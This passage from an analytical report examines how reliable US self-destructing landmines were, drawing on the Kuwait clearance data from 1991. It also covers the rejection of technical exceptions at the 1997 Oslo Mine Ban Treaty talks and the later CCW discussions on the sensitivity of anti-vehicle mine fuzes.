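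The proving-ground count is poor evidence that the battery backup works, although the department cited it. A mine that explodes within 15 days leaves no battery to inspect on day 90. Engineers could test the backup by disabling the timers of many mines and waiting to see whether the batteries run down, but neither the delegation's paper nor the white paper mentions such a test. The 99.999 percent figure must therefore rest on something else, presumably knowledge of the batteries and tests of the parts.

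A battery fails dangerously when it lasts too long. The official deadline for it to run down was 90 days in the fact sheet and the white paper, 120 in the Senate report, and 90 to 120 in the programme office's briefing to GAO. For a mine set to four hours, even 90 days is 540 times the intended life. The battery is a good answer to the fear that a mine will kill someone years after a war, but it does little to protect a family that returns the following week.

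### Risk measured in mine-years

The American government had another reason to believe that the exact failure rate mattered less than its critics thought. It argued in the white paper that the danger from a mine is directly proportional to how long the mine stays active. The delegation based its mine-year measure on this reasoning.

The delegation did not show how it calculated a 99.6 percent cut in risk for mines built to the treaty standard, but a comparison with a mine that lasts 30 years reproduces the figure. If 90 percent of mines stay active for 30 days and the other 10 percent for 120 days, the average is 39 days, a cut of 99.6 percent. This leaves out the one mine in 1,000 that the treaty allows to work after day 120. If each of those lasts 30 years, the average rises to about 50 days, the cut falls to 99.5 percent, and those mines account for about a fifth of the remaining danger.

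Actual American mines do better, even by their critics' figures. Consider mines set for four hours with a battery that dies after 90 days. If the timer fails once in 10,000 times, the average mine is active for about 4.2 hours. If it fails in 5 percent of armed mines, the worst reading of the field manual, the average is 4.7 days. Both averages are less than a thousandth of the active life of a mine that lasts 30 years. This was the government's best argument, because it holds even if the reliability figures are very wrong.

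The white paper illustrated the point with two imaginary minefields, one of which contains American self-destructing mines, both anti-personnel and anti-vehicle. The other contains long-lived anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which the Mine Ban Treaty permits. After 30 years the first field is harmless, while the second is as deadly as when soldiers laid it. The example exposes a gap in the treaty. It supports putting timers in anti-vehicle mines, but it does not show that armies should keep anti-personnel mines.

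The National Research Council's committee of independent experts, which had access to classified information, took a similar view of the American mines. It judged them safe, by which it meant that they endangered American troops and noncombatants no more than other weapons of war did. The committee advised that if the United States joined the Mine Ban Treaty, it should keep these mines during any transition. It also warned that some alternatives the treaty allowed might be less humane.

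Over a shorter period, the failure rate matters a great deal. Raising the timer failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 20 makes the average active time about 27 times longer. Nearly all of the increase falls in the three months after the mines should have become inactive, when people often return home and clearance teams start work.

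## What clearance teams found in Kuwait after the 1991 war

The 1991 Gulf War was the only large combat test of American self-destructing mines. The services reported using 117,634 of them. If one timer in 10,000 failed, as the Department of Defense claimed, about 12 mines should have outlasted their set time. An American clearance company reported finding 1,977 unexploded mines in one of Kuwait's seven clearance sectors. This is good evidence that far more than 12 mines stayed on the ground, but it says little about how reliable the timers were, because nobody established how many of the mines found had ever armed.

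### Where the mines fell

Almost all the mines were Gators. According to figures GAO collected from the services, aircraft dropped 1,320 Gator bombs containing 116,770 mines. Marine artillery fired the rest, 432 anti-tank RAAM mines and 432 anti-personnel ADAM mines. These totals are the number of bombs and shells multiplied by the number of mines each one held, so they include any mines that a faulty dispenser never released.

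Aircraft dropped Gators on Al Jaber airbase in southern Kuwait, along the flanks of American forces, and around bridges and culverts in Iraq where Scud missile launchers might hide. The Marines fired their mines north of Al Jaber to strengthen a defensive position. The airbase lay in the sector that the American company later cleared, but the Scud sites were outside it. The services could not say how many mines fell in each place.

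### How CMS counted

In April 1991 Kuwait was about to choose American, British and French companies to clear its desert. No civilian firm had ever taken on a job like it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Private Firms to Begin Clearing Mines*. The American sector went to Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS) of Tampa, Florida, under a $134 million contract that allowed four months for preparation and 18 for clearance. *Operation Desert Sweep*, written by CMS vice-president Fred Dibella (1992) while the work was under way, explains that Kuwait first divided the country into six sectors, partly to reward members of the coalition, and later added a seventh for Turkey.

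CMS employed more than 500 people, about 150 of them retired American military bomb-disposal experts. It split its sector into 36 parts. Survey teams searched each part, fixed the position of ordnance by satellite, and recorded its type and condition in a database. Clearance teams then destroyed or removed what these teams had found, and the company's own inspectors checked the ground.

Kuwait paid for ground that it accepted as clear, however many items CMS had found there, so the company had no financial reason to inflate its count. It also had little reason to identify every item correctly, because destroying a mislabelled mine cleared the ground just as well.

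Clearance began in about February 1992, a year after the fighting. Even the longest-lasting batteries should have been dead for months by then. CMS gave the U.S. Army its results in July 1993:

| Mine | Reported used | Found by CMS | Found, as a share of those used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gator, anti-tank | 89,235 | 205 | 0.2% |
| Gator, anti-personnel | 27,535 | 841 | 3.1% |
| RAAM, anti-tank | 432 | 746 | 173% |
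| ADAM, anti-personnel | 432 | 185 | 43% |
| All types | 117,634 | 1,977 | 1.7% |

The RAAM figures cannot both be right, the ADAM share is hard to believe, and the Gator figures are also odd. About three quarters of the Gators used were anti-tank mines, but four fifths of those found were anti-personnel mines. If both kinds had failed at the same rate, CMS would have found about 800 anti-tank and 250 anti-personnel mines, which is nearly the reverse of what it reported. Anti-personnel Gators may really have failed far more often, or someone may have swapped the two labels. Neither GAO nor the Department of Defense raised the possibility of a swap, which would not change the total.

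### Two American replies

In September 2002 the Department of Defense answered a draft of GAO's report. The department called the CMS data "questionable" and complained of "misidentified ordnance and confused nomenclatures of landmine systems". Its main example was that CMS had reported 746 RAAM mines, although American forces had fired only 432. CMS had also reported evidence that mines had been used against an aircraft. The department replied that mines can deny an enemy the use of an airfield but are not used to attack aircraft, and GAO removed the example.

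The objection about RAAM is sound. CMS had listed those 746 mines as "M75", the designation of a different anti-tank mine, which soldiers scatter from a ground dispenser. The services reported using no M75s, although they had taken 43,900 to the region. Either CMS mislabelled what it found or American forces laid mines that appear in no surviving record. The second is plausible, because the Army told GAO it was unsure whether it had laid two minefields of an unknown type.

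Misidentification could also have affected the other rows. CMS reported destroying over a million pieces of ordnance, including 350,000 mines. If its teams had wrongly recorded one item in a thousand as an American mine, they would have added about 1,000 false entries. However, its technicians had all trained at the U.S. Navy's bomb-disposal school, and the company's report included photographs of ADAM and RAAM duds.

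The discrepancy is still large without the doubtful rows. Excluding the RAAM mines reduces the count to 1,231, and excluding the ADAM mines as well leaves 1,046 Gators, or 0.9 percent of those used. That is about 90 times the failure rate the department claimed.

Seven weeks before the department's letter, the United States had given other CCW members a different account. It said that American forces had used 165,030 self-destructing mines and that clearance teams had later found and destroyed 1 percent of them, or about 1,650. These mines had broken or never armed. None had worked after its set time or self-destructed late, and there were no known civilian or friendly casualties.

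The American paper did not explain its total of 165,030, which is 47,396 higher than the total the services gave GAO. The 1 percent figure may well have come from CMS. The company's final count is 1.2 percent of 165,030, and the ICRC's 1996 study, citing CMS, had reported about 1,700 mines, or 1.0 percent. If CMS was the source, American officials defended the mines in Geneva with a count they dismissed in Washington as unreliable.

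The absence of known casualties from American mines is also weak evidence. The services attributed 81 American casualties to mines, but identified the mines as Iraqi in only 35 cases. According to GAO, casualty reports often confused mines with other ordnance. One document recorded that a soldier had set off a mine by hitting a trip wire, while another said the same soldier had stepped on an Iraqi cluster bomb. The department replied, correctly, that there was no evidence that American mines had caused any of the unexplained casualties, but the records could not rule it out.

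### GAO's defence of the count

GAO answered that the department had criticised the CMS data without supplying any of its own. It also pointed out that the Army's project manager for mines had visited the clearance operation and, in a trip report of November 1992, judged the company's techniques, training and recording of ordnance to be thorough and accurate. He had also seen unexploded American ordnance himself. His account is useful because he had no obvious reason to favour CMS. His office later gave GAO the proving-ground results in which no mine remained live. But he visited eight months before CMS submitted its final count, so he could not vouch for the numbers in the table.

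The department had also relied on the company's data. The Army used them in a 1996 study to compare the cost of clearing a battlefield with the cost of fitting self-destruct fuzes to other munitions, and the department used the results in a 2000 report to Congress.

GAO interviewed seven former CMS employees, from a retired major general to a retired sergeant first class, and all of them believed the company's figures were accurate. But GAO did not examine the evidence CMS had used to compile the figures, so its support for the count depends on the credibility of the people who made it.

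### The count against the claim and the treaty

CMS found 1.7 percent of the mines used, going by the services' total, or 1.2 percent going by the delegation's. If CMS identified the mines correctly, the share left on the ground was higher, because these percentages leave out the other six sectors and Iraq. Contractors from other countries also cleared large amounts of ordnance, but GAO could not obtain their figures. Multiplying the CMS count by seven would probably overestimate the total for Kuwait, since Dibella described the American sector as reportedly the most contaminated.

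The next table shows how many mines would remain under several assumptions. The American claim and the treaty limits apply to armed mines, and their rows count every mine as armed. The other row uses the rates at which Gators broke or failed to arm in tests.

| Assumption | Of 117,634 mines | Of 165,030 mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 timer in 10,000 fails (American claim) | 12 | 17 |
| 1 mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days (treaty limit) | 118 | 165 |
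| Mines break or never arm at the Gator test rates | about 5,200 | about 7,300 |
| 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days (treaty limit) | 11,763 | 16,503 |

The treaty limits date from 1996, so they did not bind anyone in 1991, but the United States used them to judge how its mines had performed. It argued that even in an "improbable worst case" its mines had performed ten times better than every CCW requirement. The argument holds for the limit on self-destruct failures, which is 10 percent. Even if every mine found had armed and failed to self-destruct, the failure rate would have been about 1 percent.

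The American worst case meets the treaty's limit on mines that still function after 120 days, with a tenfold margin, only if the backup worked. If all 1,650 mines had stayed live, the rate would have been ten times higher than the limit. For the rate to be ten times lower than the limit, the batteries would have had to disable all but about 16 of them.

The treaty's percentages also apply to activated mines, and the number that armed in the CMS sector is unknown. If only 15,000 armed there, and all 1,977 mines found were armed ones whose timers had failed, the failure rate would be 13 percent, above the treaty limit. This is an extreme case, but the surviving records don't exclude it.

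### Never armed or failed to self-destruct

GAO compared the 1,977 mines found with the 12 failures expected, but the two numbers covered different faults. The department's claim was about timers in armed mines, whereas CMS counted every unexploded mine it found, including any that had broken or never armed.

Mines that broke or failed to arm could account for all the Gators that CMS found. At the test rates, they would have made up about 4.4 percent of the Gators used. If roughly 23,600 Gators, a fifth of the total, fell in the CMS sector, these failures would explain the 1,046 found there even if every timer had worked. Faulty dispensers may have added more, since 7 of 58 failed in tests. This was the best American argument. The delegation in Geneva made it briefly, but the department left it out of its letter to GAO.

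The American delegation explained what could have happened but offered no evidence that it did. Finding out which of the intact mines had armed would have required examining their fuzes and batteries, and neither GAO nor the delegation described any such examination.

CMSI/EODWSI's *Standard Operating Procedures Explosive Ordnance Disposal Operations in Kuwait* (1992), the clearance teams' field manual, required them to destroy ADAM, RAAM and Gator duds where they lay and prohibited them from dismantling any ordnance. These were sensible rules for dangerous work, as 84 clearance operators died during the clean-up of Kuwait. However, by following them, the teams destroyed the evidence about the timers along with the mines.

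Former CMS staff told GAO that the mines had not self-destructed as designed and that the teams had treated them as hazardous. That precaution does not show that the mines had armed. Department of Defense experts agreed that duds left after the self-destruct time may be hazardous, whereas the delegation claimed that the mines left in Kuwait were harmless.

The most worrying testimony came from CMS staff, who said that what they thought were Gator duds had exploded with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war. They guessed that the desert heat was responsible. If they were right, some of the mines could still explode long after their batteries should have died. The delegation's assurance that no mines had self-destructed late would then be true only in the sense that the timers had not set them off.

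But the witnesses were recalling events from about ten years earlier, and GAO did not report when the explosions happened or how many there were. Some may have come from the roughly 118,000 unexploded cluster submunitions in the sector, about 60 for every American mine that CMS reported.

### Mistakes in using the mines

The ICRC study questioned dud rates calculated from components alone, because a mine with reliable parts may still fail to self-destruct if a crew under the stress of war drops it from the wrong height or at the wrong speed, or sets the fuze incorrectly. Blagden, the study's main author, had found several inaccurate deliveries himself during clearance operations in Kuwait.

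A single mistake can spoil every mine in a bomb, and a failure rate calculated mine by mine can miss this. An Air Force Gator bomb holds 94 mines, so the 1,046 Gators that CMS found would fill about eleven of the 1,320 bombs dropped. Unless CMS swapped the labels, the finds probably did not all come from a few bad drops, because eleven bombs would hold about 790 anti-tank and 240 anti-personnel mines, a different mix from the one CMS reported.

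A mine that hits the ground too hard may break or never arm, which leaves more work for clearance teams but no live mine. But a wrong fuze setting can make mines more dangerous. If a crew selects 15 days instead of the planned 4 hours, the mines stay active for at least 12 days, and troops may enter the field while it is still lethal. A fuze test would not count this as a failure, because every timer would have worked correctly.

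Troops face the same danger when the setting is correct but nobody tells them about the minefield. An Army report quoted by GAO found that the Air Force had flown more than 35 Gator missions "without reporting or recording the missions". During the ground offensive, units manoeuvred through Gator minefields they did not know existed. A timer limits how long the danger lasts, but soldiers still need to know where the mines are and when they will expire.

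### Why the dispute stayed open

When GAO began its review in 2001, many of the records had been lost or destroyed. The headquarters that directed the war had kept none, and the services had no central archive of war records. The Defense Department could not calculate how many mines its forces had used by subtracting the number they brought home from the number they took.

Experts in the department suggested that the mines in Kuwait had malfunctioned or crews had misused them, that dud rates were higher than reported, or that American forces had used many thousands more mines than the services' records showed. The last explanation would fit the delegation's higher total, but would not show whether the mines had armed. Choosing between these explanations would have required an accurate record of what fell in the sector and an examination of what CMS recovered.

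Even without the missing records, specialists could have tested the claim about timers by examining a random sample of the recovered mines. If they had examined 300 of the 1,977 and found that none had armed, then by the rule of three, at most about 1 percent of the 1,977, or 20 mines, would have armed and failed to self-destruct. That is close to the 12 failures the department's claim implied. If 30 of the 300 had armed, the total would have been about 200, far too many for the claim to be true. The work would have been dangerous, and somebody would have had to order it before the teams blew the mines up.

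## The 1997 ban negotiations and the rejected technical exceptions

When governments met in Oslo in September 1997 to write a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, the reliability of the American mines was still unsettled. The conference rejected every exception for mines with better technology, without ruling on whether the technology worked. Most delegations had already committed to a comprehensive ban, and the conference rules favoured them.

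The talks grew out of disappointment with the 1996 protocol. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged governments to sign a ban in Ottawa before the end of 1997, and Austria drafted a treaty. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) describes the negotiations from the perspective of two members of the ICRC's delegation. To take part fully in the Oslo negotiations, a government had to endorse the Brussels declaration of June 1997, which called for a comprehensive ban. Other governments could only observe.

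If delegates could not agree, they could decide by a two-thirds majority, whereas the CCW required consensus. A government that wanted an exception therefore needed support from about 60 of the 90 full participants counted in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin 1997). African states made up about a third of the participants and were united against exceptions. No vote took place, because the chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, and his deputies judged where the majority lay.

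### The word "primarily"

Amended Protocol II defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. The ICRC feared that a government would take a mine that plainly killed people and claim that it had another primary purpose. Austria's first draft of the ban treaty kept the word "primarily", and opinion at a meeting in Vienna in February 1997 was about evenly split. The ICRC and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, pressed to remove the word, and Austria's second draft left it out.

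Without the word "primarily", an anti-tank mine with an anti-handling device might count as an anti-personnel mine, because it explodes when a person tampers with it. When CCW members adopted the protocol in 1996, Germany and more than 20 other delegations declared that they understood "primarily" to keep such mines out of the definition. Austria turned that understanding into a separate sentence, under which a mine designed for vehicles does not become an anti-personnel mine just because it has an anti-handling device. Sweden and the United Kingdom worried about having different definitions in two treaties, but the change remained.

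### Mixed systems

On the opening day, the United States delegation proposed an exception for the anti-personnel mines in its mixed systems (document APL/CW.9). It pursued this exception through the definition of an anti-handling device. The draft definition covered a device that was part of the mine, linked or attached to it, or placed under it. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, adding "or near" would have exempted three American anti-tank systems from the ban.

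Delegates asked what "near" meant. One negotiator told Velin that the proposal was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". The comparison is fair because an anti-handling device protects the mine it belongs to, whereas a separate anti-personnel mine can kill someone who never touched an anti-tank mine or knew that one was there. The White House called these mines "submunitions, i.e., anti-handling devices", but defended them by citing the results of tests on 32,000 anti-personnel mines.

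The American delegation made a better argument when it said that mixed systems threatened civilians less than the anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices that the draft allowed. Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices* reports that Canada and Norway replied that the draft did not allow such mines if an innocent act could set them off. Its account of the talks comes from Stephen Goose, deputy head of the ICBL delegation. Canada and Norway's reply addressed what triggers a mine but not how long it stays active, and the treaty sets no time limit for anti-vehicle mines.

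The treaty did not ban the anti-tank mines in the American dispensers, but the White House considered the anti-personnel mines in the same dispensers essential, because without them enemy foot soldiers could quickly clear a path. In *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* (Clinton, 1997), the president complained on 17 September that the treaty's exception for anti-tank mines was "written in such a way that doesn't cover ours". He promised alternatives to self-destructing anti-personnel mines by 2003, and by 2006 in Korea, and said the programme would remove all anti-personnel mines from the American arsenal. Human Rights Watch later pointed out that the commitment left out anti-personnel mines in mixed systems.

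Congress had already passed a one-year ban on mine use in 1996 that made no exception for mines with timers, so the U.S. Army concluded that the ban effectively prohibited mixed systems too.

### Korea and the transition period

The proposed exception for Korea (APL/CW.8) covered activities in support of a United Nations command that had concluded an armistice, which in practice meant the American-led command in South Korea. It did not depend on better technology, and the mines there included long-lived ones. Clinton defended the mines on geographic grounds, saying that 37,000 American troops and their allies faced a million North Koreans 27 miles from Seoul, and that the mines lay in marked areas where no civilians lived.

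Some retired commanders disagreed. Human Rights Watch's *Retired Generals Renew Call for Total Antipersonnel Mine Ban* (July 1997) drew on Army documents from 1972. According to those documents, American defensive minefields caused more of the Army's mine casualties in the Korean War than enemy mines did, and the enemy captured 100,000 of the 120,000 mines in one shipment. James Hollingsworth, who commanded American forces in South Korea from 1973 to 1976, wanted a complete ban. Another retired general, Henry Emerson, said mines had done "more harm than good in Korea".

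This evidence damages the case for long-lived mines in Korea. It is weaker against self-destructing mines, which an enemy could not dig up and reuse years later. *Military Leaders Oppose Bill Outlawing Anti-personnel Land* (Kozaryn, 1997) reports that 24 retired four-star generals urged Clinton that same month to resist any moratorium on self-destructing mines, so the two groups were partly arguing about different weapons.

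When the Korean exception failed, the United States asked for a nine-year deferral that would let it keep mines in Korea. This request had better prospects because CCW members had accepted a nine-year deferral in 1996 and Japan also wanted a grace period. Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton about dropping every demand except a long deferral. Delegates discussed a transition period open to any country, but the United States did not think the version on offer would let it join early, and the idea lapsed. Clinton said afterwards that he had needed both a transition period and protection for the anti-tank systems, so a deferral alone would probably not have been enough.

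On 16 September the American delegation obtained a 24-hour suspension to look for support. Its head, Eric Newsom, announced the next day that he had found none, RFE/RL (1997) reported. Delegates then approved the text in less than half an hour, according to Celina Tuttle, a campaigner writing in Peace Magazine. They formally adopted it on 18 September.

### Australia's proposal for mines that spare civilians

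Australia proposed exempting mines whose effects could be limited exclusively to combatants (APL/CW.2). To qualify, a mine would have to distinguish a soldier from a farmer, and a fighting soldier from one who had surrendered. The American case for mixed systems rested largely on how soon a mine stopped being dangerous, but a timer could not make these distinctions.

The conference did not approve the proposal. According to Maslen and Herby, this was at least partly because delegates did not believe that any such mine existed or was under development. Delegates had no device to examine, so their refusal was not a finding that engineers could never build one.

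Australia may have wanted to keep the option of using anti-personnel mines again. It had suspended its use of them, but told the United Nations in 1997 that it would review the suspension if its security became substantially worse.

An exemption for a weapon that nobody had would have done no harm at first. But later any manufacturer could have claimed that its mine qualified, and treaty members would have had to decide what counted as proof. Under the adopted text, a government with such a mine would have to persuade two thirds of the members voting at an amendment conference to allow it. This could keep a useful invention illegal for years, even if it was safer for civilians than artillery. But an army that wants to limit a blast to combatants can already lawfully have a soldier watch the ground and fire the charge, because the treaty's definition covers only mines designed to be exploded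 by a person's presence, proximity or contact.

### Anti-handling devices and the innocent act

The draft defined an anti-handling device as one that activates when someone tries to tamper with the mine. The United Kingdom proposed adding "or otherwise disturb" (APL/CW.32). This would have widened the exemption, since a child who stumbled over a mine and set it off would also have disturbed it. Norway suggested "or otherwise intentionally disturb". Canada, Belgium, Chile and Zimbabwe (speaking for the Organisation of African Unity) supported Norway, while Sweden preferred the British wording. The United Kingdom accepted "intentionally" the next day.

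That word is the basis for the "innocent act" reading. If a farmer brushes against an anti-vehicle mine and it explodes, the device that set it off was not an anti-handling device as the treaty defines one, so the exemption does not apply and the mine is banned as an anti-personnel mine.

The treaty does not explicitly prohibit anti-vehicle mines that function as anti-personnel mines, so the reading that it bans them depends partly on what delegates said. On 8 September Australia asked delegates to recognise a consensus that such mines were prohibited, and according to Landmine Monitor, nobody objected. Maslen and Herby say only that "a number of States" invoked the doctrine. The lack of objection is also weaker evidence than treaty text would be, particularly when a government later has to decide whether to destroy its stocks.

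In practice, a fuze cannot detect intention. It registers a tilt, a pull or a change in pressure, whether the cause is a soldier trying to lift the mine, a child kicking it or a layer of snow. Deciding which devices are legal therefore means deciding how much disturbance a mine must withstand without exploding, and the treaty sets no figure.

In the Landmine Monitor fact sheet, Human Rights Watch considered trip wires, break wires and tilt rods (upright rods that fire the mine when something pushes them over) too easy to set off by accident. For many other devices, it found too little data on the force needed to trigger them. It listed dozens of anti-vehicle mines whose legality it thought governments should clarify. In 2000 the Institute for Policy Studies reported that the signatories still had not settled which devices were allowed. Although the negotiators had avoided measuring how often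 timers failed, their successors still had to measure how sensitive fuzes were.

### The argument over verification

In April 1997, 121 countries attended a meeting in Bonn on verification, for which Germany had prepared a paper of options. Some governments saw the ban as a disarmament treaty and wanted detailed checks. Others saw it as a humanitarian rule and thought a clear prohibition mattered more than verification. The ICRC took the second view, pointing out that most countries had respected earlier weapons bans that had no provisions for verification. Norway, Sweden and Switzerland later argued that a demanding verification system might discourage governments from joining.

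The dispute over verification continued in Oslo, mainly between Germany and Mexico. Germany wanted more than self-reporting. Mexico at first opposed any verification, both on legal principle and because it thought verification was impractical. Leklem reports in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty* that the United States, despite seeking exceptions for its own mines, also wanted stronger provisions for exchanging information and sending fact-finding missions.

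Under the compromise, each member reports every year on its mine stocks, mined areas and the mines it has destroyed. A member has 28 days to reply if another member questions its compliance. A meeting of members can then decide by majority vote to send a fact-finding mission for up to 14 days, on at least 72 hours' notice. The 1996 protocol has no comparable procedure.

A mission under the Mine Ban Treaty also has a simpler task, because it only has to establish whether a government has used, made or kept prohibited mines, not how many of them would fail. Finding the mines can still be hard. A senior diplomat told Velin that the system did too little to establish who was using mines and tried to monitor things nobody could track, because mines are easy to make, smuggle and hide.

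### For and against a ban without technical exceptions

Campaigners feared that if the United States won an exception for mines with timers, other governments would seek exceptions for different reasons. A witness before the Parliament of Australia saw some good in "technological fixes" but thought mines would disappear only if governments came to "anathematise them entirely".

A ban also removed the need to trust each government's tests. An exception for reliable timers would have required the members to set a permitted failure rate, as CCW members had in 1996, and to find a way to check that mines met it.

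Fairness counted against the exception too. Few countries outside NATO had mines with timers. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States had about ten million "smart" mines and four million "dumb" ones. An exception for smart mines would have let it keep roughly 70 percent of its stock while Angola and Mozambique gave up all of theirs. Defenders of the exception could reply that long-lived mines were the ones killing people years after wars, and that other countries could buy timers. But even at the American estimate of less than $20 a mine, a poor army might not have been able to afford them.

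Even if a mine's timer works perfectly, the mine is dangerous until the timer runs out. The White House's assurance that American mines posed no threat to civilians applied only "after hostilities have ended", but families may flee across a minefield during the fighting. Salon (1997) reported that Senator Patrick Leahy, who led the campaign for a ban in Congress, called the use of anti-personnel mines a "war crime".

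The obvious drawback of a ban without exceptions was that major military powers, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, were not expected to sign it. American officials preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which included Russia and China. More than half of its 61 members had not committed to signing the ban, and the officials said these countries accounted for at least half of the world's past activity with anti-personnel mines.

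Delegates told Velin that Russia and China would not sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future, so weakening the treaty to satisfy the United States would probably not have brought them in. Refusing the exceptions therefore probably kept out only one major power, although an important one. The ICRC also pointed out that most countries had come to observe the 1899 ban on expanding bullets even though two major powers had voted against it.

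The second objection was that the treaty treated short-lived mines like permanent ones. Clinton said that self-destructing mines were "not causing the problem" and that, as far as he knew, they had never killed or injured a civilian. The records from Kuwait were too poor to confirm that they had harmed no civilians, but he was right that they were not the main cause of deaths after wars. The comparison in mine-years also favours short-lived mines, even if their timers are much less reliable than the United States claimed.

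The American case was strongest if only the United States used the exception, because it had a test programme and battery backups. But a treaty exception would have been open to every member, including governments with poorer factories and no published tests. Other members would have had to accept those governments' claims about their mines or set up the inspection system that CCW members had failed to agree on.

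### What decided the outcome

Doubts about reliability had helped turn the ICRC and others against technical limits before 1997, but those doubts seem to have had little direct influence on the Oslo negotiations. Maslen and Herby, Velin, and Goose describe disputes over definitions, Korea, deferral and verification, but none mentions a debate about failure rates or proving-ground tests. Velin contrasts Oslo with the 1995 talks in Vienna, which had dealt mainly with the use of mines and their technical specifications.

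Delegates also refused exceptions unrelated to technology. One government proposed letting countries use mines "under exceptional circumstances" for their national security, and the others rejected this because they thought any such exception would undermine the whole treaty. The American exceptions would probably have failed for the same reason, even if the United States had proved that every timer worked.

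Many governments also objected to the nature of the weapon. The United States and the United Kingdom did not want the preamble to imply that anti-personnel mines were inherently unable to distinguish civilians from combatants. They lost, and the preamble ends with the principle that "a distinction must be made between civilians and combatants", though it does not say that every mine violates this principle. Austria's first draft said that anti-personnel mines were deemed to have indiscriminate effects, but Austria removed this after complaints that it implied governments had been breaking the law.

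The treaty is therefore poor evidence about how well American timers worked. Australia's proposed exception is the only one for which a technical doubt is on record as a reason for refusal, and that doubt was about targeting. Delegates did not believe that anyone had a mine that could spare civilians.

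## Mine fuzes designed to tell one target from another

When delegates met in Oslo, many anti-vehicle mines already had fuzes that a person on foot would not set off. These fuzes respond to signals such as weight or vibration, which can distinguish a truck from a person, and perhaps a person from a cow, but not a truck carrying soldiers from one carrying civilians. Governments discussed fuzes for five years without seriously addressing that problem.

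### What each fuze measures

In March 2001 the ICRC invited government experts to Geneva to work out which anti-vehicle mines a person could set off by accident. The ICRC's *Report on the Technical Expert Meeting on anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuses* (2001) describes the fuzes by type. Germany's *Sensitive Fuses for Anti-Vehicle Mines* (2003) added data from 19 governments. The table combines the two reports' descriptions with examples of everyday civilian objects that could give the same signal.

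| Fuze | What it measures | What else could give the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Force on a plate | A bus or a loaded cart, or a person if the threshold is low |
| Tilt rod | A sideways push on an upright rod | Any vehicle, or a person brushing past |
| Magnetic | Nearby metal, or a change in the magnetic field | A car, tractor or plough |
| Acoustic | A pattern of sound | A civilian truck, or voices and footsteps if the design is poor |
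| Seismic | Vibration in the ground | Farm machinery or footsteps |
| Passive infrared | Heat | The engine of a civilian vehicle |
| Active infrared | A break in a beam | Anything that crosses it |

Some pressure fuzes fire at only 10 kg, so a small child could set them off. Several experts wanted a minimum of 150 kg. One calculation started from the lightest military transport, a dispatch rider on a motorbike. The soldier and his equipment weigh about 75 kg and the motorbike 100 to 150 kg, for a total of 175 to 225 kg. With a threshold of 150 kg, a person walking would not set off the mine, but the dispatch rider would, and so would a farmer on the same motorbike.

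Weight limits are also less exact than they look. The experts warned that the force needed to set off a mine in the field can differ greatly from the manufacturer's figure, and that some reconnaissance vehicles put less pressure on the ground than a person does. A better design also checks how the weight is spread. One hydraulic fuze needs 150 to 200 kg across 300 mm of its surface, which a single footstep is unlikely to produce.

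A tilt rod lets a mine attack a tank anywhere across its width, not just under the tracks. The rod works as a lever, so a light push near the top sets off the mine. In some mines, as little as 1.5 kg is enough. The experts found it hard to imagine a working tilt rod that a person could not set off. Canada treated tilt-rod mines as anti-personnel mines and therefore as banned, according to the ICRC's table of national positions (2006). Breakwires, which fire a mine when something snaps or crushes them, have the same weakness. Human Rights Watch reported that France's defence ministry had acknowledged that a person could unintentionally set off two of its breakwire mines.

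Magnetic fuzes are much safer for people on foot. It takes a lot of metal to trigger one, because an oversensitive fuze would explode as a tank drove past the mine instead of over it. The experts doubted that a radio or a hand tool would trigger one in practice, but thought that a civilian car or tractor almost certainly would.

Acoustic and seismic fuzes compare the sound or ground vibration they detect with a known pattern, or signature. The experts could not name an anti-vehicle mine that relied on either kind alone, and a seismic sensor cannot locate its target precisely. Designers therefore combine sensors. In one roadside mine, an active infrared sensor detects the approaching target and a passive one determines when the mine fires.

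Combining sensors makes accidents less likely, and the experts pointed out that manufacturers had little reason to build an expensive mine that would go off under the wrong target. This argument is convincing for pedestrians but less so for civilian vehicles. The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD, 2016) described anti-vehicle mines as usually meant for tanks and armoured personnel carriers, "but also trucks and lighter vehicles". A fuze that ignored every truck would therefore miss some intended targets.

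A higher weight threshold would not have saved the 13 passengers killed on the Afghan bus that the United States cited in July 2002. The news report did not identify the mine, but a bus is heavy, noisy and hot and contains a lot of steel, so it could set off any fuze in the table. The American paper nevertheless made no proposal about fuzes. American officials had another example in March 2006, when 28 members of a wedding party died in the Pakistani province of Baluchistan after the tractor pulling their trailer set off a mine, according to DefenceTalk's *US to Reduce Impact of Anti-Vehicle Mines*.

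### The talks on sensitive fuzes, 2002 to 2006

The United States and Denmark began pressing for new rules on anti-vehicle mines in 2001, as Arms Control Today's *Anti-Vehicle Mines Proposal Falters* recounts. A group of experts from CCW member states then discussed the subject until 2006, and Germany led the work on fuzes.

In a 2003 paper, Germany sorted eleven fuzes and sensors into four categories. It could not recommend trip wires, breakwires or tilt rods at all. It put magnetic sensors in the safest category, "reasonably risk-free", although the same table listed a "continuous high level of risk to civilian vehicles". The two statements are compatible only if the categories measure the risk to people on foot.

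The final draft, printed in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report on the Work in 2006 on Mines Other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2006), did not deal with buses or tractors either. It cut the categories to three and put magnetic and pressure fuzes in the best one. The guidance was in a voluntary annex, and states "should, to the extent feasible" follow it. An alternative version, which also left out buses and tractors, dropped the list and asked states only to design future mines to minimise accidental activation "by a person".

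The annex was more precise about timers than about fuzes. It repeated the 1996 limit of 10 percent failures but added "a 90 percent confidence level", which an army could reach by testing 22 mines without a failure. A footnote left each state to assess the reliability of its own timers. The annex set no limit on how often a fuze could respond to the wrong object, so there was no comparable standard to test fuzes against.

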